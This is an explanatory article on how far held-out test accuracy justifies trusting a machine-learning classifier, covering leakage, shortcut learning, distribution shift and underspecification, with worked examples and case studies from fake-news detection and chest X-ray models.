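# Does held-out accuracy justify trusting a model, and what can global explanations add?

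## What are held-out accuracy, trust and a global explanation?

A machine-learning classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into "spam" or "not spam" and photographs of moles into "benign" or "malignant". Developers collect examples whose right answers, or labels, they already know, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels well. The finished program is the model. It may contain millions of these numbers, so people can't tell whether it works by reading it and have to test it.

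Developers usually test a model by measuring its held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions it makes on labelled data kept out of training. A high score is the standard reason for trusting a model enough to release it. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make complex models understandable, have argued that a high score is not enough on its own. Some propose adding a global explanation, an account of how the model behaves over a whole population of cases.

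### Training, validation and test data

A model's score on its training data nearly always overstates how well it will do on new cases, because it was fitted to that data. A program that merely stored every training example would score 100% on them and be useless on new cases. Researchers therefore keep some data out of training and use it to test the model.

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes the common division of data into three parts. Developers use the training data to set the model's internal numbers, and the validation data to make choices such as which type of model to use, when to stop training, or how high a probability has to be before the output becomes "malignant". They use the test data only when the model is final. Many papers write "validation" where they mean the test, but once a result has influenced a decision about the model,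 the cases behind it are development data, whatever the paper calls them.

The test score estimates the model's expected accuracy on further cases drawn in the same way. If *f* is the model and (*X*, *Y*) is a new case with its label, this expected accuracy is the probability that *f*(*X*) = *Y*. Nobody can observe that probability, so developers use the proportion of test cases that the model labels correctly. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, note that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average, but that it applies to the particular model trained on the training portion. Many developers then retrain on all their data and release a slightly different model, which has no test score of its own.

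The method is attractive because it assumes very little and doesn't require developers to understand the model. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) points out that the guarantee holds for any model, training procedure and training set, provided the test cases are independent draws from the target population.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gets 376 of 400 held-out test cases right, an accuracy of 94%. Another 400 cases from the same source would have given a slightly different accuracy, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a proportion *p* on *n* independent cases, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.94 × 0.06/400) ≈ 0.0119, or about 1.2 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives a 95% interval of roughly 91.7% to 96.3%.

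The "95%" describes the procedure. If someone drew many test sets of this size and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of them would contain the model's true accuracy. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many test cases.

This textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve, and it does poorly on small test sets. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies. With 100 cases per test, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. A model that answers every question correctly also gets an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is certain. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval,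 which is about 91.2% to 95.9% for 376 correct answers out of 400, though the choice of formula hardly matters at this size.

Accuracy is also an average over whatever mix of cases the test set contains. Baygin and colleagues give the example of an 18-case test set with only one positive. A model can get 17 cases right, for an accuracy of 94.4%, but a single positive case provides almost no evidence of how often the model detects positives.

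The interval of 91.7% to 96.3% is valid only if the cases the model is used on come from the same source as the test cases and the test data was not used to choose the model.

Held-out examples must also be independent draws from the same source. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short brain-wave recordings, 20 from each of 30 people. If recordings from the same person correlate at 0.6, the 600 carry about as much information on new people as 48 independent recordings, so a confidence interval computed with *n* = 600 would be far too narrow.

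The condition on choosing the model is easy to break without noticing. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate models on 400 cases each, and every model has a true accuracy of 94%. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 96% by luck alone. A developer who picks that model and reports that score will overstate its accuracy by about two percentage points.

The calculation does not show whether either condition has been violated. A model may owe its score to a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but has no lasting connection with it. Its accuracy may fall to 60% once the cue is gone, but the interval computed beforehand would still have been 91.7% to 96.3%.

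### Trust in a prediction, trust in a model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) separates two meanings of trust: being willing to act on a single prediction, and being confident that a model will behave reasonably if released. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient the model has diagnosed with flu needs the first kind, while a hospital deciding whether to install the software needs the second. Held-out accuracy bears directly on the hospital's decision but helps the doctor much less, because a model that is right 94% of the time overall may be right far more or far less often for patients like this one.

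A user can reasonably act on some of a model's predictions without having confidence in the model as a whole. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical model with two possible outputs that is right half the time, no better than a coin. If an explanation showed that the model was more reliable for some groups of people than for others, a user could reasonably act on its predictions for those groups.

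Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish a trusted model from a trustworthy one. Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is the model's ability to keep to some stated "contract", such as being correct or not discriminating by race. Either can exist without the other. Trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it, and they suggest testing this by making the model worse and seeing whether people's trust falls. If users trust a model because its screens look polished, their trust will not fall, and it was unwarranted even if the original model was good. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of work from two AI ethics conferences, observe that some writers use "trustworthiness" for an objective attribute of the system and others for the user's perception of it. The second usage loses the distinction between a trustworthy model and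 a trusted one.

According to Jacovi and colleagues, a good test score can warrant trust in a model, but only indirectly. They describe trust that comes from a model's observed behaviour as "trust in the evaluation scheme". Someone who trusts a classifier because of its 94% test accuracy is trusting that the test cases resemble future cases. The other source of trust is seeing how the model reaches its decisions and finding that this matches one's own idea of sound reasoning. For a complex model, seeing this requires an explanation.

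### Local and global explanations

A local explanation explains why a model made one particular prediction. In Ribeiro and colleagues' illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole population. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines an explanation as a simple model that closely approximates the complex one on some region of possible inputs. The region is a small neighbourhood around one case for a local explanation, and the whole range of inputs relevant to the task for a global one.

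A loan example in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) shows why a good local explanation can be a poor global one. A model turns down an applicant whose income is below its threshold. Income alone explains that decision, because the model would very probably turn down anyone else with the same income. Koriche and Bounia score such an explanation by how likely the model is to give the same answer to two applicants who agree on the features it lists. The local score compares the applicant in question with a random one, while the global score compares two random applicants.

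Suppose the model approves only people with high income and low debt, and that half of all applicants have high income and half, independently, have low debt. Income alone scores 1 for a low-income applicant, because the model always rejects them, but only 0.5 for a high-income applicant, because the decision then depends on debt. Averaged over all applicants, income scores 0.75. Income and debt together score 1, so the pair is the better global explanation, even though income alone was a perfect local explanation for the applicant the model turned down.

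Many explanations are feature attributions, which score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Suppose a linear model predicts rent by adding 12 euros for each square metre, and the average flat measures 60 square metres. For a flat of 70 square metres, the attribution for size is 12 × (70 − 60) = 120 euros. More complex models have no single coefficient for each feature, and methods differ in how they estimate attributions without one.

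A surrogate is a simple, readable model fitted to imitate a complex one. For example, a decision tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions can be fitted to the outputs of a large neural network. A surrogate can imitate the whole model or only its behavior on inputs similar to one case, as in LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the outputs of the model it explains. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines a surrogate's fidelity to a classifier as the share of cases on which the two agree. A surrogate tree that agrees with the 94% classifier on 360 of the 400 test cases has a fidelity of 90%.

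That figure is calculated without the true labels. With two categories, the tree's own accuracy could be anywhere from 84%, if all 40 disagreements fall on cases the classifier got right, to 96%, if 24 of them correct the classifier's 24 errors. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found a gap between fidelity and accuracy in data on medical insurance costs, using R², where 1 is a perfect match. A linear surrogate matched a neural network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, however, the network reached 0.87 and its surrogate only 0.67, less than the 0.78 of an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data. An explanation of a model needs high fidelity, but high fidelity is not evidence that the model is right.

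### Two families of global explanation

A complete description of a complex model would be as complex as the model, so every readable global explanation leaves something out. There are two broad ways to leave things out.

One kind of global explanation is a representative set, a few explained predictions chosen to stand for the model's behaviour in general. Explaining every case separately produces hundreds or thousands of explanations, more than anyone will read, but many are near-duplicates. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) reports that for many problems as few as five local explanations can closely reproduce a model's outputs. The reader gets concrete cases but depends on the person or algorithm that selected them.

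The alternative is a model-wide summary, which describes the model directly. It can be a surrogate for the entire model or a ranking of features by importance. A developer can produce the ranking by shuffling the values of one feature at a time among the cases and measuring how much the model's error grows. Summaries can also use human-level concepts, such as "stripes", instead of pixels. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar (2025) characterises global methods as describing a model's average behaviour across a dataset. Because of this averaging, a feature that decides the outcome for a small group of people but is irrelevant to everyone else may rank near the bottom.

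### What the 2016 paper claimed

Ribeiro and colleagues called the usual evaluation by held-out accuracy useful for many applications, and described their representative set as "complementary to" summary statistics such as held-out accuracy. They objected to relying on the score alone. Data in use often differ from the data collected, and accuracy may not be what the developers ultimately care about. The score can also be inflated by leakage, which is information in the training and test data that will be missing or uninformative in use. They cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model that used the number would score well on held-out patients from the same dataset, and looking at its predictions would not reveal why. An explanation that listed "patient ID" among the reasons would reveal the problem to anyone who knows that an ID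 number is not medical evidence.

So the argument depends on the explanation being true to the model, and on the reader knowing enough about the subject to recognise a bad reason. Held-out accuracy is still needed, because a list of reasons doesn't show how often the model will be right. A model with 70% held-out accuracy will be wrong on about three in ten cases like the held-out ones, even if all its reasons look sensible.

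## How can a model do well on held-out data and badly in use?

A model with 94% held-out accuracy will be right about 94% of the time in use if the test cases are independent of the training cases, come from the same source as future cases and played no part in choosing the model. The inputs must also carry the same information in use as they did in the test. Even then, the model can do badly in use if its users care about something other than accuracy.

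### Leakage

Leakage breaks the first condition. In Ribeiro and colleagues' patient ID example, the ID could predict the diagnosis if, say, a cancer clinic and a screening programme had each issued their own block of numbers. Held-out patients from the same dataset got their numbers in the same way, so a rule like "high numbers mean cancer" works on them too, but it stops working at a hospital that numbers its patients differently.

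Leaked information can also come from the doctors the model is meant to help. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink partly recorded the diagnosis, but in use the model would help make that diagnosis, so the ink would not be there yet. More held-out images of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because the ink does predict the label in those images and the most accurate possible model for them would have to use it.

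### Duplicates and repeated testing

Test cases are not independent of training cases when some appear in both sets. Suppose one test case in five also appears in the training data, and the model has memorised all of these but gets 90% of the others right. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 90% = 92%, two points higher than its accuracy in use. The same thing happens with language models when benchmark questions appear in the training text.

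Using one test set repeatedly to choose between models breaks the condition that the test data play no part in the choice. Luck already added about two points to the score of the best of 20 equally good models, and it adds more when there are more candidates or the candidates are weaker. If 1,000 classifiers each guess at random on the same 400 cases, half of them positive, the best will score about 58% but will still be right only half the time in use. Developers can inflate the test score further by adjusting each new model in response to the last score, because the test cases then gradually become training data.

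Keeping the test set until the end protects against lucky scores but not against a fault that the validation and test data share.

### Shortcuts shared by training and test data

Developers usually collect one dataset and split it at random, so any shortcut in the training portion also appears in the validation and test portions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that a model relying on the shortcut keeps its high accuracy through model selection and the final test. Their examples include a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag and one that recognised wolves by snow. Such models can do badly in use because future cases do not come from the same source as the test cases.

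Suppose a model has to sort cases into two equally common categories. A content cue, such as the shape of a lesion, matches the label in 80% of cases everywhere. A shortcut, such as a mark left by one clinic's camera, matches it in 95% of the collected cases but only 50% of the cases in use. On held-out data, model A, which follows the shortcut, scores 95%, and model B, which follows the content cue, scores 80%. A developer who selects by held-out accuracy picks A, which is right 50% of the time in use, no better than chance, when B would have been right 80% of the time.

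A larger test set would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. With 400 held-out cases, the 95% intervals are already about 93% to 97% for A and 76% to 84% for B, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

Training one model on both cues doesn't solve the problem either. If the two cues go wrong independently of each other, only the shortcut is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of the collected cases, and only the content cue is right in 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%. The shortcut is therefore right in 19 out of 23 cases where the cues disagree. The most accurate rule for the collected data is to follow the shortcut every time, so the content cue never changes an answer.

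The held-out data contain a warning, but it is hard to spot. The shortcut is wrong in 5% of the cases, or 20 out of 400. Model A gets all 20 wrong, and model B gets about 16 of them right. A developer who already suspected the camera mark could score those cases separately. To anyone else, A's 20 errors would look like the ordinary mistakes of a good model. Delzer and Bender found that the scarcity of such cases also makes a model harder to repair, because a validation set with so few of them doesn't reliably show which corrected model is best.

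Model A's accuracy in use equals the rate at which its shortcut matches the label, so A beats B wherever that rate stays above 80%. The held-out score gives no information about whether it does.

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, found a case similar to model A in a study of Urdu fake news. In one collection, the fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. Haroon trained a language model on this collection and measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged articles that are fake) with recall (the share of fake articles that the model flags). Averaged over both classes, F1 was 0.929 on held-out articles. Haroon then ran the model on a second collection, where both kinds of article averaged 160 to 170 words. It labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles as fake, although only half the collection was fake, so its accuracy was about 50%. Haroon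 attributes this to length, because nearly every article in the second collection was long by the standards of the first. A model trained on the second collection, which had no such difference in length, scored 0.954 on its own collection and 0.771 on the first. The two collections also differ in topics, so length may not account for the whole drop.

### Distribution shift

A model that has learned no shortcut can also do worse in use than on held-out data, because the mix of cases can change. Suppose a classifier is right for 98% of adults and 78% of children. If 80% of the collected cases are adults, its held-out accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 78% = 94%. In a children's clinic where only 20% of patients are adults, its accuracy will be 82%, even though it classifies each patient as before.

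Distribution shift includes changes in the inputs (such as a new type of camera), in how common each label is, and in how a cue relates to the label, which is what happened to model A. A shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy until this last kind of shift occurs, so both often appear in explanations of the same failure. They need different remedies because a developer can sometimes remove a shortcut before release, while a shift depends on where other people use the model.

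### A metric that differs from the real goal

Held-out accuracy can be well estimated and still be the wrong measure of how useful a model is. Only 39 of the 3,807 chest X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed pneumonia. A program that always answered "no pneumonia" would have been 99% accurate on them while missing every case. One of the study's models found 38 of the 39 cases, but its accuracy was only 23.8% because it also flagged 77% of the X-rays without pneumonia.

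Medical researchers therefore often report the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is or on the threshold above which the model raises an alarm, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee that the threshold in use is sensible.

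The labels may also not match what doctors need. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show the tube, and a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the condition. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, such a model might do well when tested at a new hospital. But it would help little in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet.

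### Underspecification

In each failure so far, some condition behind the held-out score does not hold. Underspecification can cause failure even when the score correctly estimates performance on data from the same source. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with nearly the same held-out performance. If those models behave differently in use, the developer can't tell from held-out performance which of them will work well.

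One change to the two-cue example shows this. Suppose the shortcut had matched the label in 80% of the collected cases, as the content cue did. Models A and B would have tied, and an arbitrary detail of training would have decided which one the developer got. In the original version, the shortcut was the better cue in the collected data, so the pressure towards A was systematic. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. They point out that if all failures were structural, models trained in the same way should all fail in the same way.

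One of their simplest examples is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person transmits the disease and *D* is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost nobody is immune, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*. A disease with β = 0.3 and *D* = 5 grows at 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 per day, and so does one with β = 0.15 and *D* = 20, so early case counts fit both equally well. But at the peak, about 6% of the population is infected at once in the first epidemic and about 30% in the second. Collecting more early case counts can't show which forecast is right.

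To look for the same problem in larger models, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the model's starting numbers. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs gave almost no indication of how accurate it would be on the pixelated ones. But every copy lost more than 50 points on the pixelated photographs, so most of the drop in accuracy was common to all of them.

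Other experiments showed larger differences. The researchers trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are, and their test scores all fell between 0.87 and 0.90. They also measured the correlation between each version's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender far more than others with practically the same test score.

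In genetics, researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed in which of several near-interchangeable genetic variants they used. All did about equally well on held-out people from the mostly British training population. Their performance varied much more widely on a "non-British" group, and the rank correlation between their results on the two groups was only 0.135. Choosing the predictor that did best on British data would therefore have been little better for the other group than choosing one at random.

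A test of medical models gave weaker evidence of the same problem. Ten models for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, identical except for their random starting values, varied more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from that camera, but the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.007). D'Amour and colleagues consider changing the starting values a conservative method, because it finds only a few of the models that the training procedure could have produced.

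### An audit of a fake-news corpus

Several of these failures occur together in a popular collection of news articles. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined its 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Researchers routinely report accuracies and F1 scores above 0.98 on this collection. Since the real and fake articles come from different publishers, a model can score well by recognising the publisher, without learning anything about whether an article is true.

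Verma first trained a classifier only on the subject field, a label such as "worldnews" or "left-news". It reached an F1 of 1.000 on held-out articles because the real and fake articles have no subject label in common. The agency's name was a second leak, appearing in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Duplicates were a third leak, since 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) in a simple random split also appeared word for word in the training data.

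Closing the leaks made little difference. A simple linear classifier given only titles and bodies had an F1 of 0.9935 with the agency's name and the duplicates still in place, and 0.9814 with all three leaks closed. Verma then deleted the 1,000 single words that counted most in the classifier's decisions, and F1 was still 0.926. Training on only 543 articles was enough for 0.933. The words with the most weight included "said" and the names of weekdays for real articles, and "video" and "featured image" for fake ones. The remaining difference between real and fake articles was in house style, spread over so many words that no list of deletions would remove it.

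To find out whether this style was a shortcut, Verma trained models on some subject categories and tested them on others. The share of fake articles also differed, at 46.1% in the ordinary test and 11.9% in the test on new topics. The table gives the results for the best linear classifier and for DistilBERT, a much larger language model with about 66 million adjustable numbers.

| Measure | Depends on the share of fakes? | Linear, ordinary test | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, ordinary test | DistilBERT, new topics |
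|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Yes | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 |
| Average precision | Yes | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |
| F1, share of fakes reset to 46.1% | No | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9993 | 0.6886 |
| Balanced accuracy | No | 0.9910 | 0.9475 | 0.9993 | 0.6131 |
| ROC-AUC | No | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 1.0000 | 0.9654 |

ROC-AUC is the AUC described above, and balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on real articles and the accuracy on fake ones. Both got worse, so the linear classifier did become less able to tell the two kinds apart. It ranked a real article above a fake one in about 1 of every 2,000 pairs on familiar topics and about 1 of every 80 on new topics.

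Average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds, fell from 0.9995 in the ordinary test to 0.9475 on new topics. The measure depends on the proportion of fake articles, and a random ranking would score about 0.461 in the ordinary test and 0.119 on new topics. The changed proportion could therefore explain part of the fall, although Verma treats the measure as immune to it and attributes the whole fall to lost discrimination. The effect is probably small, because average precision was 0.9964 in Verma's test on later articles, of which only 11.3% were fake.

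The fall in F1 from 0.9905 to 0.8067 is harder to split between causes. Verma attributes most of it to the changed proportions and a badly placed threshold, since resetting the share of fakes brings F1 back to 0.9427. But if the classifier had kept its original error rates, the drop to 11.9% fakes would have lowered F1 only to about 0.97. Most of the fall comes from the changed proportions combined with a higher rate of false alarms. The share of real articles that the classifier wrongly flagged rose from 0.6% to about 5.5%, and false alarms lower precision much more when real articles outnumber fakes by seven to one. As a result, about 30% of the articles it flagged were real.

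DistilBERT did better than the linear classifier in the ordinary test, with an F1 of 0.9995 on validation data, but much worse on new topics. There it lost 12.9 points of average precision, compared with 5.2 for the linear classifier, and flagged about 77% of the real articles as fake. Verma repeated the training with five random seeds, and every version had lower average precision on the new topics than the linear classifier. Verma's explanation is that no publisher in the corpus has both true and false articles, so a model can score well without learning about truth, and a more powerful model learns the style more thoroughly. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one larger model. DistilBERT also received punctuation and digits that Verma had removed for the linear classifier, and these may have given it extra stylistic cues.

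The linear classifier's F1 on later articles was 0.9774, presumably because the publishers hadn't changed their style, so that test would have given false reassurance. The three models that Verma tried did badly on a different corpus, LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements rated by fact-checkers. Their ROC-AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was as accurate as always answering "real". Some of this failure may be due to length, since LIAR's statements average 18 words and the original articles about 415. Even so, there is no sign that the models had learned anything about truth that they could apply elsewhere.

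### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Zech and colleagues found the same problem in medicine. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested them on held-out patients from both and on patients from Indiana University's hospitals. The network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined held-out patients, but only 0.815 on the Indiana patients.

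This happened largely because pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, which made the hospital itself a strong clue to the label. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network could identify an X-ray's hospital with more than 99.9% accuracy, partly from metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

The pooled network's AUC was only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients, so its 0.815 at Indiana was no worse than its performance within either training hospital. The figure of 0.931 was misleadingly high because it partly reflected the network's ability to tell the hospitals apart.

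To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of the patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out patients and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out patients but fell to 0.641 at Indiana. This is strong evidence that the hospital clue inflated the held-out score. It is less certain how much the clue harmed performance elsewhere, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the intervals around its figures are wide. Across the whole study, the drop in performance at outside hospitals was statistically significant in only three of five comparisons.

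Recent studies mostly report smaller losses. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies that tested models both internally and on outside data, and found a median fall in AUC of about 0.03. Only six studies, all of CT or MRI scans, met their criteria, and some models did much worse than the median. One model for detecting neck fractures correctly cleared 94% of uninjured patients in its internal test but only 70% in a group of older trauma patients. Suleman and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. Results vary as widely in other fields of medicine. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists a brain-scan classifier whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a new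 hospital and a voice classifier whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78.

In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) trained five models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on two other American collections. With higher-resolution images, their AUCs were only 0.009 to 0.027 below those of models trained on those collections. This suggests that a good outside model can perform nearly as well as a local one. But to interpret a developer's held-out result, a hospital would need to know how far a model's score drops outside the collection it was trained on, which this comparison doesn't measure.

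A small drop also doesn't mean that a model is free of shortcuts. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that edits a real chest X-ray to add one disease while leaving the rest largely unchanged. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, should not make a model more confident that the patient has a hernia. But in the models tested, adding one disease commonly raised the predicted probability of others, as if signs of illness in general were evidence for each disease. Some of this may be due to the tool, which often enlarged the heart when asked to add something else, although radiologists rarely saw unrelated diseases in the edited images. A new model trained on both real and edited images relied much less on these cues, and in tests on outside data its AUC was higher for five of the six diseases than that of a model trained only on the real images.

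## When does held-out accuracy predict performance on new data?

Researchers have tested large numbers of models a second time, on newly collected data, and compared the two scores to find out how often held-out accuracy fails as badly as it did for the pneumonia models.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs used as standard tests for image classifiers. By 2019, researchers had been testing new models on the same images for almost ten years, so some of the apparent progress might have come from repeated testing. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, using photographs from the same sources and giving labellers the same instructions.

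Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and a straight line predicted their new scores well. For CIFAR-10, in percentages, the line was

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7.

One network scored 93.5% on the original images, so the formula predicts 85.3% on the new ones. It actually scored 85.2%.

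Chance can't explain drops of this size, because with 10,000 images the 95% interval extends at most about one point either way. Recht and colleagues argue that repeated testing is also an unlikely cause. If later models had adapted to the old test images, their gains would have been smaller on new ones. But each extra point on the original test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. They concede that repeated testing could have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which this comparison would not reveal.

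Their preferred explanation is that the new images are slightly harder. Suppose a classifier with skill *s* gets an image of difficulty *t* right with probability Φ(*s* − *t*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *z*. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its accuracy on the whole test is Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). A harder test, with a higher μ and the same σ, lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) equally for every classifier.

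This fits the CIFAR-10 results closely. The best classifier fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and a much weaker one from 85.6% to 73.1%, but both drops are about 0.45 on the Φ⁻¹ scale. The slope of 1.7 is therefore roughly what a harder test would produce when the original scores are close to 100%, so it doesn't have to mean that better models are more robust.

Small choices in collecting the images can make a test this much harder. Recht and colleagues asked at least ten online workers per image whether an ImageNet candidate showed the object in question. They then built three test sets and checked the labels in each by hand. One set matched the original images in how often workers picked them, and average accuracy on it was 11.8 points below the original score. On images that at least 70% of workers picked, it was 3.2 points below, and on the most-picked images it was 2.1 points above. The main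 results use the matched set, which may be somewhat harder than the original because the matching is imprecise with so few workers per image.

### Predicting a score and predicting a ranking

The original ImageNet scores predicted well which of two models would be better on new data, but they overstated how often a model would be right by more than ten percentage points. A hospital could use such scores to choose between two models, but they would be too high to rely on when deciding whether to install a model at all.

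Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models and many kinds of distribution shift in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They put both accuracies on the Φ⁻¹ scale and measured how well a straight line fitted them. R² was 0.996 for 219 models tested on the new ImageNet images. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classify satellite images, even though they were trained on images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Each satellite model's test score was its accuracy on the world region it handled worst. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs from new cameras, where R² was 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

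In experiments on several of these tasks, changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the same line. A developer who raises held-out accuracy on such a task can expect accuracy on the shifted data to rise too.

The line doesn't reliably show which of two models with similar scores will do better on new data. The top ImageNet model, at 82.9%, came third on the new images, and the fourth, at 82.5%, came first, though both scored 72.2% on those images after rounding. The scores of D'Amour and colleagues' 50 ResNet-50 copies were even closer together, which helps explain why they didn't predict accuracy on pixelated photographs.

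Predicting a model's score requires knowing where the line is, which normally takes labelled data from the new setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate the line from unlabelled cases. Developers can count how often two models give the same answer without knowing the right answer, and where accuracy follows a line, agreement between models tends to follow nearly the same one. Haroon recommends a cruder check that also needs no labels, looking at the mix of answers a model gives on a new collection. The Urdu model that called almost every article fake would have failed this check.

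### When the correlation breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues also found no usable line for Camelyon17, a medical task in which models detect tumours in breast tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on held-out images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from another hospital. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph tissue. Training on artificially varied images reduced the spread considerably but didn't eliminate it. Some of the spread may come from the test set, because images from one hospital resemble each other and so count as fewer independent cases. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, filling the test set with near-duplicates increased the spread.

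The researchers' mathematical account suggests when the lines should fail. It treats the two categories as two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and moves them in a random direction. The shift then multiplies every linear classifier's accuracy on the Φ⁻¹ scale by about α/γ. The random direction hardly matters because, with so many dimensions, it is almost certainly nearly at right angles to whatever the classifier relies on.

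That reasoning fails if the shift affects something only some models rely on, such as a shortcut that stops working. It also fails if the clouds change shape. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44 if the noise was equally strong in every direction, but 0.93 if it varied in the same pattern as the images.

Held-out accuracy can even be negatively correlated with accuracy in use, as mixtures of models A and B from the two-cue example show. Suppose each model follows the shortcut (95% right on held-out data, 50% in use) in a randomly chosen share *s* of cases and the content cue (80% right in both) in the rest, with *s* varying between models. Held-out accuracy is then 80 + 15*s* per cent, and accuracy in use is 80 − 30*s* per cent, so each extra point on held-out data comes with a two-point drop in use. If the shortcut were still right 90% of the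 time in use, accuracy in use would be 80 + 10*s* per cent, and ranking the models by held-out accuracy would put them in the correct order.

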